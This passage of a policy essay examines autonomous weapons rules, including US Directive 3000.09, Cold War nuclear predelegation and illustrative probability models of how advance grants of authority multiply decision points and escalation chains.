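| Permitted targets | Fast objects in the air | One object | Ships or aircraft of listed types |
| Checks | Identification signal and the crew's veto | Match with the last image | Whatever the sensors can confirm |
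| Passing it on | Shared radar data, separate launchers | None | Possible between weapons in a swarm |
| Expiry | The crew changes the setting | Minutes | A time and area that the commander chooses |

### Directive 3000.09

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that this phrase never appears in the policy.

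Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

The 2023 version also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", whereas the 2012 version limited only the time. A weapon that cannot stay within both limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for missile launchers for two hours. It finds one with ten minutes left, but the launcher drives over the ridge and out of the valley. The drone must then break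 off or get operator input, and if its communications link is down, it can only break off.

Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That is true, but the rule sets no maximum for either. A commander who intends an attack on any landing ship in the Taiwan Strait over the next month has set a time and an area, so a weapon that sinks a ship there on day 29 has complied. The rule therefore protects well against a weapon that exceeds its authority, but weakly against a commander who grants it too much.

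Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including defences like Aegis and Patriot when an operator supervises them and they protect bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. They must aim at objects, not people. In 2012 the exemption covered only weapons located with the people they defended, who could walk over and shut one down. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended it to networked weapons located elsewhere and to weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles. Scharre notes that when a weapon protects an uncrewed vehicle, the attacks need not be sudden or massed. So the Navy could put an automatic air defence on a ship with nobody aboard without the senior review, provided its design lets a remote operator intervene.

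Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only what an operator has selected, are also exempt. The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. This usefully distinguishes choosing particular ships from choosing a description of ships. However, a weapon's classification depends on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons could operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change in written orders could therefore turn such a weapon into an autonomous one without any change to the machine.

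The directive forbids regional commanders from making that change without approval. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and a request for a waiver would probably come during a war scare. Since 2023 any one of four officials can make that request, whereas previously three had to ask together.

Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

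Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, argues that the directive explains how to get permission to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when to launch one. He would require trained and certified staff, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and an investigation whenever a weapon hits something it should not have. He also warns against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels. Following that advice would move these decisions down the chain of command, which Eisenhower had tried to prevent with nuclear authority.

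### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. No replacement appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest version outsiders can read, though it may no longer be in force.

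The department had already shown signs of wanting looser rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo on AI in January "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. "Apparently" is a sensible qualification, because the requirement was part of a formal directive that the department had not yet rewritten.

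Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could lead to attacks on American or allied troops. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also quotes the letter's concern that the United States might lose its bases in a host country if an accident killed civilians there, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an accident.

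Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would keep the review process and the phrase about human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require weapons to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would forbid using autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for safeguards in the final bill.

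A strict reading of the supervision requirement would exclude many of the weapons planners want for the Pacific, because nobody can supervise or stop a drone without a communications link. The committee probably did not intend this, since it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Unless the final text specifies what happens when supervision fails, the Pentagon will have to decide.

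### Britain and China

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that countries have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, which makes their rules hard to compare. A British commander could apparently send out a weapon much like one the American directive would allow, although Britain's policy sounds stricter. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepted that this could mean either supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Setting limits beforehand is an advance grant of authority. Britain has not published anything as detailed as the American rule on ending an engagement.

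China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very few of them. For example, the definition included only weapons that could not be stopped once started, so a drone with an off switch would not count. This was a diplomatic position, and China's rules for its own forces are not public.

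### Crisis orders and lost contact

Governments can order wider authority for a weapon during a crisis, and plenty of public evidence shows that they do. A captain puts Aegis into automatic mode when an attack looks likely, and a headquarters moves its batteries from "weapons tight" to "weapons free". Whoever gives the order knows at least part of the situation and can reverse the order while communications last.

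A weapon could also become authorised to use force because it has lost contact, without anyone deciding at that point that it should. No public source appears to document such an arrangement for an autonomous weapon in any country.

The best-known candidate comes from Libya. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The manufacturer denied that the drones chose targets by themselves. Even if the panel was right, its description suggests that the drones had the same permission whether or not they were in contact with an operator.

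The 2023 directive omits a 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons that lost contact could attack only targets already selected. The deletion removed a clear warning to designers, but it may matter less than it seems, because a weapon designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires a senior review for that. The old rule was not an absolute ban either, since three senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside it.

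The automatic defence on an uncrewed ship comes closest to gaining authority from a loss of contact. If the ship loses contact, it is still permitted to fire, but its supervisor can no longer stop it. The 2023 directive requires a design that lets operators intervene, but has no specific instruction for when they cannot. A cautious navy would make the weapon hold fire after losing contact, but an attack might then sink the ship.

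The lack of public evidence is only weak reassurance. Governments kept nuclear predelegation secret for decades, and the Pentagon does not discuss individual autonomous weapons. An army that had given its drones such a rule would also have good reason to hide it, because an enemy who knew the trigger could set it off.

### The case for deciding beforehand

The older military argument for advance authority is the need for speed. A supersonic sea-skimming missile may come over a ship's horizon less than a minute before it hits, and ten may come at once. Few people object to automatic defence in this situation. Deveraux describes it as a generally accepted necessity and treats it as teamwork between people and machines.

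The argument from jamming supports advance authority for attack as well as defence. People are also scarce, and an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, as CSIS says Ukraine does, cannot give each one a crew of six.

Deveraux adds, much as Horowitz does, that people exercise their judgement before launch, so in his view a human is always in the loop. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody is responsible, but it is weaker against the objection that nobody is watching after launch. An officer who plans carefully and launches a drone at dawn still cannot know that a hospital ship will enter the area at ten.

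### The case for a human decision each time

A person who approves each attack may notice something the advance authorisation did not account for, such as a tank crew climbing out with their hands up. Separate approvals also slow the damage from a mistake. If software confuses fishing boats with landing craft, a person may notice after the first boat is hit, but a hundred weapons authorised in advance could already be diving at their targets by then.

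The evidence that people catch such errors is mixed, and human approval did not prevent two mistaken shootings. A person approved the shot at the Tornado. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's equipment correctly showed it climbing.

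These failures suggest that human approval is worth having when the person has some time and a source of information other than the machine's own label. The Patriot crew had about a minute and a partial view of the sky. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a false warning in 1983, could at least look for confirmation elsewhere. An army that requires an operator to press a button every four seconds, based on a coloured box on a screen, loses most of the benefit of human approval, even though a person still formally makes the decision.

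Always requiring a separate human decision for each engagement would weaken missile defence considerably and gain little. The case for this rule is much stronger for attacks on ships, vehicles and people, where a delay of some minutes often means only a missed target. It is weaker when the communications link has failed and the missed target is a landing ship carrying several hundred soldiers.

### An advance directive for weapons

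Devitt's advance control directive, modelled on a patient's medical directive, would have people make careful judgments in advance. For a drone meant to attack landing ships, the commander might first test it in simulations with ferries, fishing fleets, decoys and damaged ships trying to withdraw. The commander would then write down what the drone may do in each case and sign the directive.

A grant of authority signed in advance would improve on a setting that an officer switches on in a hurry. People think better when they are not under attack, and investigators could compare the signed document with what happened. The commander would also have to settle all six parts of the grant, including how it ends, or leave a visible blank in the document.

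Medicine's experience with living wills is discouraging, however. In *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will* (2004), Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that patients often cannot predict what they will want, and that their instructions frequently fail to reach or guide the people treating them. An autonomous weapon would at least receive its instructions reliably, but its commander would find prediction harder than a patient does, because an enemy has every reason to create a situation that the commander did not simulate.

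The comparison also fails on consent. A patient's directive has moral force because patients are deciding about their own bodies. A commander who issues a directive is deciding about other people, such as the crew of a ferry in the Taiwan Strait, who have not consented. The commander's directive can show who is responsible for an attack and how carefully they thought about it, but it cannot make the attack acceptable the way a patient's signature makes it acceptable to withhold treatment.

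### Starting a war that nobody chose

Even a weapon that works perfectly can cause a political disaster. An uncrewed American ship might be patrolling near Taiwan during a crisis, with its air defences on automatic, when a Chinese pilot flies fast and low towards it, as pilots sometimes do to intimidate a ship. The aircraft fits the rule for firing, so the ship shoots it down and kills the pilot. The admiral who approved the setting wanted to protect the ship, and the president may not have known about it. Neither of them chose to fight China, and nor did Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. China's leaders must still decide how to respond to the pilot's death.

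The usual reply is that people have always been able to cause such incidents. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba wanted to fire on an American U-2 spy plane. They could not reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, so his deputy gave the order without permission from Moscow. A missile shot down the plane, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. President Kennedy decided not to retaliate. A single engagement does not start a war by itself, because leaders on the other side can still decide how to respond.

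Kennedy's restraint was partly luck, since his advisers had expected to attack a missile site if the Soviets shot down a plane. The Soviet officers could also have decided to let the U-2 go, because they knew there was a crisis and could think about the consequences. An automatic defence checks speed and heading, and would hold fire because of a crisis only if someone had written a rule for that.

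The objection applies mainly to patrols in peacetime and during crises. It has much less force once a war has begun, because political leaders have already made the most important choice. Directive 3000.09 does little to address the objection, because it defines an "unintended engagement" as hitting something that commanders did not intend as a target, and the Chinese aircraft fitted the description they had approved. Rules of engagement could address it by barring uncrewed patrols from using automatic modes until a political leader has authorised hostilities. The ships would then be most exposed to a surprise attack in the hours before that order came.

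## How advance grants multiply decision points

If a navy sent out 500 uncrewed ships with automatic defences, each able to fire without anyone's approval, a war could begin in as many as 500 places. The danger would depend both on the number of ships and on whether they would make mistakes separately or all at once, which nobody can tell by counting them.

Two decision points are statistically independent if a mistake at one does not change the chance of a mistake at the other. Suppose two generals may each fire without asking the other, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing wrongly in a crisis. If their errors are independent, both will fire wrongly in about one crisis in a million. If the only thing that could mislead them is a radar they both watch, both will fire wrongly in about one crisis in a thousand, although their authority to fire is unchanged.

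The number of decision points depends on how many people hold the authority to use force, not on how many weapons they have. A squadron leader with 12 bombers is one decision point, and giving him 12 more would make a mistake more damaging but no more likely. Letting each of the original 12 pilots take off on his own judgement would add a dozen decision points with the same number of weapons. Mid-Cold War American war plans called for thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons, according to the National Security Archive, but that figure does not show how many officers could decide to fire one.

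The number of decision points also changes during a conflict. Narang points out that some states hand over the ability to fire only after a war has begun. A government may therefore have far more decision points a month into the fighting than it counted in peacetime.

### Ellsberg's account of the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg provided much of the evidence that nuclear authority spread beyond the commanders Eisenhower had named. In 1959 and 1960 he worked on a study of nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, who led American forces in the Pacific. Felt let the researchers talk to anyone and see anything, and they visited every command post in the region, including the Seventh Fleet's command ship.

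Ellsberg (2009) writes in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that Eisenhower had authorised commanders like Felt to launch nuclear operations in a crisis if they lost contact with Washington. Felt had given his own subordinates similar authority in case they lost contact with him. The link between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, and so did the link between Hawaii and the western Pacific.

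Suppose each failure lasted an hour. A base in the western Pacific would lose contact with Washington whenever either link was down, which would be nearly two hours a day. A break in the second link would also cut off the commanders of many bases at once.

A blogger using the name George Washington (2017), in *Daniel Ellsberg*, reproduced an interview in which Ellsberg said that Felt had delegated authority to the Seventh Fleet and to various commanders, and that they had delegated it to others, so that majors and colonels might end up deciding. In an early version of this account, carried by The Press in 1977, Ellsberg recalled a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who "felt he could order these planes into action".

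Declassified papers support this account for the higher levels of command. Eisenhower authorised senior commanders in advance, and his rules allowed the authority to pass down as far as the commander of a numbered fleet, which would include the Seventh. Ellsberg's date of 1958 falls between Eisenhower's approval of the general authorisation, in May 1957, and his approval of the detailed instructions for it, which the National Security Archive puts in late 1959.

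In *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, an extract from his 2017 book, Ellsberg writes that the theatre commanders passed the authority on with Eisenhower's authorisation. On the released evidence, that could be true of fleets but hardly of an airfield commanded by a major. A major ranked far below the lowest permitted level, and Eisenhower wanted to approve particular cases of onward delegation himself.

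Burr reports that Eisenhower also insisted that the six or seven commanders who read the instructions certify they had shown them to nobody else. If a commander complied, a major could have known the conditions only second-hand. He might have heard that he could act if cut off, but not how large an attack had to come first. The Joint Chiefs seem to have feared roughly this when they warned commanders to make sure that nobody assumed the authority through misinformation.

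Daily outages alone would not have freed Felt to act, because the instructions also required an attack. If he had to try every other channel first, as the Atlantic commander did, he also could not have acted just because a single circuit was dead. It is much less clear that a major several levels down would have followed the same procedure.

The newspaper reported in its opening sentence that some officers down to the rank of major had presidential authority, but its details show only that one major believed he had it. That belief may be enough to count him as a decision point, because an officer who sincerely thinks he is authorized to attack, and who has armed planes on the runway, can start a war whether or not the president would have agreed. The difference between a formal grant and an informal belief matters more for the remedy, since a president can cancel a grant by changing an order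 but has to find out about a belief before he can correct it.

Many weapons were available for acting on such a belief. Ellsberg counted more than a thousand tactical aircraft with hydrogen bombs within range of the Soviet Union and China. On Okinawa he watched a daily drill in which pilots got ten single-seat fighter-bombers ready to take off within ten minutes.

The account of the lowest ranks depends mainly on Ellsberg's word. He had copied his papers on nuclear command and meant to publish them. In WhoWhatWhy's interview *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War* (2017), he says his brother buried them at a rubbish dump in Tarrytown, New York, where a tropical storm shifted the ground and swept away the markers. He reconstructed the story from memory, surviving notes and material he had prepared for his lawyers in the 1970s.

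Ellsberg had unusual access, and he described Eisenhower's grants publicly two decades before the government confirmed them. He also briefed McGeorge Bundy in January 1961, so he may have been one source of the warning about subordinate commanders that Bundy sent Kennedy that month. Some officers well below the named commanders probably thought they could act alone, but how many did, and how far down, remains uncertain. According to Ellsberg, Kennedy left Eisenhower's grants in place, including the onward delegation to subordinates.

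### One holder, seven and five hundred

Suppose that each holder has a 0.1 percent chance of using force wrongly in a crisis. This number, like the others in the calculations that follow, is illustrative, and nobody knows the real one. If the holders' errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one wrongful use = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is each holder's chance of error and n is the number of holders. The chance that everyone gets it right is 0.999 raised to the power n, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a wrongful use. This is 0.1 percent with one holder, 0.7 percent with seven, and 39 percent with 500.

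Onward delegation can quickly turn seven holders into hundreds. If each of seven commanders authorises seven subordinates, there are 56 holders, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is 5.4 percent. If each of those subordinates authorises seven more people, there are 399 holders and the chance is 33 percent. A president who had authorised only the first seven would still think the chance was 0.7 percent. Ellsberg thought that probably no president had ever known how many people felt authorised.

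More holders also make a response more certain, which is the reason for having them. Ellsberg, quoted in an Arms Control Association book review, accepts that without delegation outside Washington "there would be no real basis for nuclear deterrence". If each holder independently has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack and responding, seven holders give a 99.2 percent chance of at least one response.

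Most of this benefit comes from the first few holders. Increasing the number of holders from seven to 500 can add at most another 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a response, but it raises the chance of a wrongful use from 0.7 to 39 percent. On these numbers, Eisenhower's preference for six or seven commanders looks sensible, though less so if holders are easier to kill. If each had only a 10 percent chance of surviving, seven would give a 52 percent chance of a response, and it would take 44 to reach 99 percent.

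The commanders' chances of survival may not be independent either. An enemy trying to prevent retaliation would attack all seven headquarters within the same few minutes, and a plan good enough to destroy one might destroy the rest. At least one commander is much more likely to survive if the seven are in different places, some in aircraft or at sea, than if they are all in similar bunkers at known locations.

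### Five hundred copies of one program

If 500 drones running the same program replace the 500 officers and always err together, the chance of any wrongful use falls back to 0.1 percent, because they either all err or none do. When they err, all 500 attack. The table counts one wrongful engagement for each holder that errs.

| | Chance of any wrongful engagement | Average number per crisis | Average number when any occur |
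|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 |
| Seven independent holders | 0.7% | 0.007 | About 1 |
| 500 independent holders | 39% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 500 copies that err together | 0.1% | 0.5 | 500 |

The officers and the drones both average 0.5 wrongful attacks per crisis, or about 500 over a thousand crises. The 500 independent officers' attacks would be spread over nearly 400 of those crises, while the drones' would all fall in one. The chance of the officers making even ten wrongful attacks in any given crisis is less than one in a billion.

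The officers are far more dangerous if a single mistake is enough for disaster. That may be true of nuclear weapons, since one explosion could set off a wider war. The reverse is probably true of drones with ordinary warheads. The other side's leaders might accept that one damaged ship was an accident, as Kennedy chose not to retaliate for one lost aircraft in 1962, but they would find it hard to believe that 500 simultaneous attacks were an accident. There could be more than 500 attacks, since a weapon with several missiles could keep firing until it ran out.

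If autonomous weapons were perfect copies of one another, which real weapons are not, adding more of them would not add independent decision points. An army that bought 500 would still have only one independent chance of error.

### What separates copies and what links them

The same program can produce different results when it receives different information. One drone may see a lorry from the side in good light while another sees it from above through smoke. One may patrol an empty stretch of sea and another a fishing ground. Drones may also run different versions of the software, and a cracked lens affects only the drone that has it. These differences make a mass failure less likely, but they also give each drone more chances to fail on its own.

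The drones could also make the same mistake for other reasons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that if one weapon's fault exists in others of its type, large numbers could fail at the same time. He calls the worst result "mass fratricide", in which many weapons turn on their own side. The causes he lists include hacking, software errors, unexpected conditions and an enemy who has learned to manipulate the weapons' behaviour.

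Training data can spread an error in the same way. If the pictures a recognition program is trained on include very few fishing boats with tall radar masts, every drone that runs the program may mistake one for a warship. Weapons that share data can also pass a false target to each other. Even systems with human crews have this problem, since other Patriot batteries with the same settings could have misclassified the British Tornado in 2003.

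Deception is probably the most worrying link, because an enemy will look for ways to deceive the drones. An enemy who finds a radio signal or a paint pattern that fools one drone can use it against all the others. Officers vary more in what fools them, and an officer who hears that a colleague has been tricked may become suspicious. The drones will usually keep making the same mistake until somebody changes the software or calls them back.

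Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may do better than people in normal conditions, but he expects them to fail badly in situations outside their programming. A low error rate in trials can therefore be misleading. Ordinary trials are good at finding the occasional mistakes one weapon makes by itself, but they can easily miss the unusual situation in which every weapon makes the same mistake.

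Suppose that half of each drone's 0.1 percent risk comes from its own circumstances and half from a fault that affects all of them. The chance that at least one drone attacks wrongly is then 22 percent, about the same as with 250 independent holders, so the fleet still has many separate chances to go wrong, as the critics claim. The shared fault also creates a 1 in 2,000 chance that all 500 drones attack wrongly at once.

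People are not fully independent either. Officers share warning systems, intelligence reports and training, and in 1961 a single fault at a relay station misled the Strategic Air Command's headquarters. The 39 percent figure for 500 officers is therefore too high if they rely on the same sources. Still, officers with the same training are more likely to disagree about what is on a screen than copies of a program, which normally give the same answer when their data and settings match.

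### When two or more must agree

All these calculations let any holder start using force alone. A government could instead require two or more holders to agree. With seven independent holders, and the same chances of error and survival as before, the results are:

| Rule | Chance of wrongful use | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may fire | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Two must agree | About 1 in 48,000 | 93.8% |
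| Three must agree | About 1 in 29 million | 77.3% |

Requiring two votes seems worthwhile because it makes wrongful use more than 300 times less likely and lowers the chance of a response by about five percentage points. Adding a third vote lowers that chance by more than 16 points to reduce a risk that is already small.

The benefit of requiring two holders to agree depends on their judging separately. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that both err is one in a million. If the holders are copies of one program and always err together, the risk stays at 0.1 percent. Even if the copies share only half of their risk, the chance that both err is about 0.05 percent, or 500 times the independent figure. A useful second check has to come from something different, such as another kind of sensor, a program that another team built from different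 data, or a person.

Agreement also requires communication, and predelegation exists largely for occasions when communication has failed. Two commanders a thousand miles apart have different evidence, which makes their agreement more reliable, but jamming may stop them from reaching each other. The table's figures for a response are therefore too high for any rule that needs a working link between headquarters. The three or four Perimeter officers Hoffman describes sat in one bunker and could always talk, but a single bomb could have killed them all, or a faulty instrument misled them all.

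People may also ignore the rule. American procedures required at least two people for any decision to use a nuclear weapon, but Ellsberg told WhoWhatWhy that units in the late 1950s and early 1960s violated this "everywhere", and that one person could always act alone. This is again his testimony, and "everywhere" is a strong word. But crews had an obvious motive to break the rule, because it also blocked a proper order whenever one of the two people was missing. If he is right, an outsider who counted decision points from the rulebook would have counted too few.

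A weapon that waits for an operator's approval also attacks only if the program proposes a target and the operator accepts it. Suppose the program makes the same mistake in all 500 drones, and each operator has a 90 percent chance of catching it. If 500 operators judge separately, about 50 wrongful attacks go ahead, or fewer if operators hear about the first few and hold back. If one operator makes a single decision for all 500, there is a 90 percent chance that none goes ahead and a 10 percent chance that they all do. A military that saves on staff by having one operator approve attacks by hundreds of drones brings back much of the risk of a mass failure.

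### Whether a bounded weapon adds a decision point

Horowitz and Deveraux argue that people exercise their judgement before launch. If so, a weapon with a fixed area, time limit and list of targets would add no decision point, no matter how many copies its commander launched.

This is right when an operator has fired a missile at a particular ship. The software may guide the missile to the wrong ship, which is serious, but the operator has already decided to attack.

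The argument that the commander has already decided to use force is less convincing for a patrol. A commander who orders 500 drones to attack any landing ship that enters a stretch of sea has not decided that an attack will happen, and there may never be one. If the program mistakes a ferry for a landing ship, the drone attacks a vessel nobody approved at a time nobody chose. It uses force without anyone's further approval, which makes it a decision point even if it has no judgement of its own. A naval mine also uses force this way, with much simpler machinery. Tight limits on time and area help a great deal, because a drone with two hours to search meets fewer ferries than one with a month, but the program still determines what counts as a landing ship.

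A commander's acceptance of this risk when signing the order does not reduce the number of ways the shooting can start. A defender of advance grants could argue that the commander did accept it, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and that may settle who is responsible.

Those who make this objection must also accept that one mistake by the commander could send all 500 drones to attack the wrong ships. If the commander's decision were the fleet's only decision point, any error in it, such as a wrong map reference or an out-of-date list of enemy ships, would go to every drone launched under the order.

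## Whether advance grants tighten coupling

When drones attack the wrong ships, the other side may shoot back before anyone notices the mistake. How far the consequences spread depends on coupling, the amount of time and slack people have between events. Critics argue that advance grants reduce both. In a 2020 article on AI in strategic decisions, James Johnson treated "pre-delegating military force" to machines as another name for "automating escalation".

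The argument runs as follows:

1. Asking for permission takes time, and the person asked may refuse.
2. An advance grant removes both the wait and the possible refusal.
3. If two opponents both hold grants, an attack by one can meet the other's trigger.
4. News of the attack may reach the next armed unit sooner than it reaches any leader.
5. A mistake in one place can therefore spread before leaders know about it.

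*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which governments that want to look tough in negotiations write stricter defence rules into the drones that guard their borders. One border violation sets off an automatic response, which crosses a deeper boundary and sets off another response. Leaders find this hard to reverse and look weak if they try. The scenario illustrates the argument but gives no evidence for it, since it assumes every step.

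### Perrow's signs of tight coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight coupling. Nobody can delay the process, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only substitutes and safety buffers are those that designers built in beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often find others that nobody planned.

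His chart classes military early warning as complex and tightly coupled, and "military adventures", like universities, as complex but loosely coupled. Armies have usually been able to wait, regroup and ask for instructions. The critics in effect claim that advance grants make ordinary operations more tightly coupled, as early warning is.

The most important sign of tight coupling here is time. PSNet (2019), an American website on patient safety, explains tight coupling, Perrow's idea, as a process that people must complete once it has started. When a supersonic missile is less than a minute from a ship, turning off the automatic setting would not give the captain time to ask anyone, so coupling was already tight before the grant. But when a drone searches a strait for landing ships, a ship it finds will often still be within reach ten minutes later, so the grant removes a delay that the situation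 allowed.

A grant also fixes the order of responses. An officer who sees a suspicious aircraft can radio it, fire a warning shot, turn the ship away, or try all three in whatever order seems best. Fire-control software can do some of these things too, but it follows an order that someone set months earlier.

Uncrewed weapons could add slack, because a navy could order a ship with nobody aboard to hold fire and risk being sunk. A captain with 300 sailors aboard can hardly let the first missile hit. It is unclear whether any navy would give that order for an expensive ship.

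An advance grant provides a substitute decision-maker when the president is out of reach, but it also removes the request for permission. That request would have passed through people who may know something the rules left out, such as a duty officer who has just heard that a friendly convoy is running late. Without the request, the only remaining buffers are the ones the grant's drafters thought to include.

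By Perrow's signs of tight coupling, advance grants do little to tighten last-second defence, which was already tightly coupled, but have a much larger effect on operations in which weapons search for targets.

### What a request for permission adds

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, accept that human approval takes time but argue that the delay allows "more accurate discernment". The delay can be very short. Scharre recounts an American air attack in Serbia in April 1999, in which an officer aboard an F-15E used the picture from a missile's nose to steer it towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the target looked like a church. The officer was still watching, and so could turn the missile towards an empty field with three seconds left. Headquarters had supplied the coordinates, so asking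 it again might have changed nothing.

Extra time helps much less when people have the wrong idea of what they are looking at. Perrow's entry describes Scott Snook's study of two American fighters that shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and no enemy had been active in the area for a year. The fighters challenged them by radio and flew past for a look before firing. (The entry places this over Iran in 1991, but it happened over northern Iraq in 1994.)

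People can also stop a weapon from repeating a mistake. Two of the Patriot system's 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war hit friendly aircraft, and Scharre argues that a version nobody could stop might have hit many more. He is probably right about the faulty criteria that led to the loss of the British Tornado, but the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was unlikely to recur.

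In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Urgent defence would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule. Five seconds would have been enough for the F-15E's crew, who were already watching the target, but the group warns that supervision under time pressure turns into rubber-stamping. It also points out that the strongest case for autonomy is when the communications link is lost and nobody can step in.

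### When one side's shot is the other's trigger

Suppose an American uncrewed ship shoots down a Chinese drone that it has mistaken for a missile. A Chinese coastal battery has advance permission to fire on any ship that destroys a Chinese aircraft, so it fires. An American drone overhead has permission to destroy any battery that fires on an American ship, and does so. Each rule looks defensive on its own, and whoever wrote one may never have seen the others.

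Many grants would not set off a chain like this. If a ship's defences may only shoot down incoming missiles, destroying one gives the other side nothing new to respond to. A chain requires a response that destroys something whose loss triggers another grant, so permission to attack launchers, ships or bases is much more dangerous than permission to intercept.

The Cold War grants were not tightly coupled either. Both sides had delegated authority in advance, but a small mistake by one side could not directly set off the other's system. An American commander who used a nuclear weapon against Soviet ships, for example, would not have set off Perimeter, because the bunker crew could act only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

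Rival programs have triggered one another in real financial markets. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. According to the official report, which Scharre summarises, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to the sales and to one another. Researchers have disputed the report, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market.

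Regulators responded with automatic "circuit breakers" that pause trading when a price falls too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre argues that war has no regulator who can pause the fighting. Most fighting is slower than automated trading, since a trading program can react in a fraction of a second while a missile may need minutes to arrive. The comparison fits electronic and cyber attacks better.

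CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, adds that if combat outpaces the people in charge, they could lose control of escalation and have more difficulty ending the war. For instance, a ceasefire order would have to reach weapons that are out of contact.

### A chain of engagements

A simple calculation shows when such a chain dies out and when it can grow. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose each engagement reaches three armed units on the other side, either through their own sensors or over a shared network. Each has a 40 percent chance of finding its trigger met, which makes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 possible responses. If people must approve each response and they stop 60 percent, only 40 percent go ahead. Each engagement then leads on average to 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 more. Those lead to 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23 more, and so on, which adds up to:

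average chain = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9 engagements

This total includes the original mistake, so on average the mistake causes about one more engagement.

Without the human stop, each engagement leads to 1.2 more on average, so the expected number rises with every round. With these numbers, about 56 percent of chains still end by chance. The other 44 percent keep growing until something outside the calculation stops them, such as empty magazines or an order that gets through.

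| Opposing units reached | Responses that people stop | Further engagements from each one | Average chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 0.48 | About 2 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.84 | About 6 |
| 3 | None | 1.2 | Can keep growing |
| 2 | None | 0.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.6 | Can keep growing |

To bring the figure below 1, people have to stop just over one response in six if each engagement reaches three units, and more than three in four if it reaches ten. The same human check is therefore less likely to be enough when a network shares every sighting with every battery.

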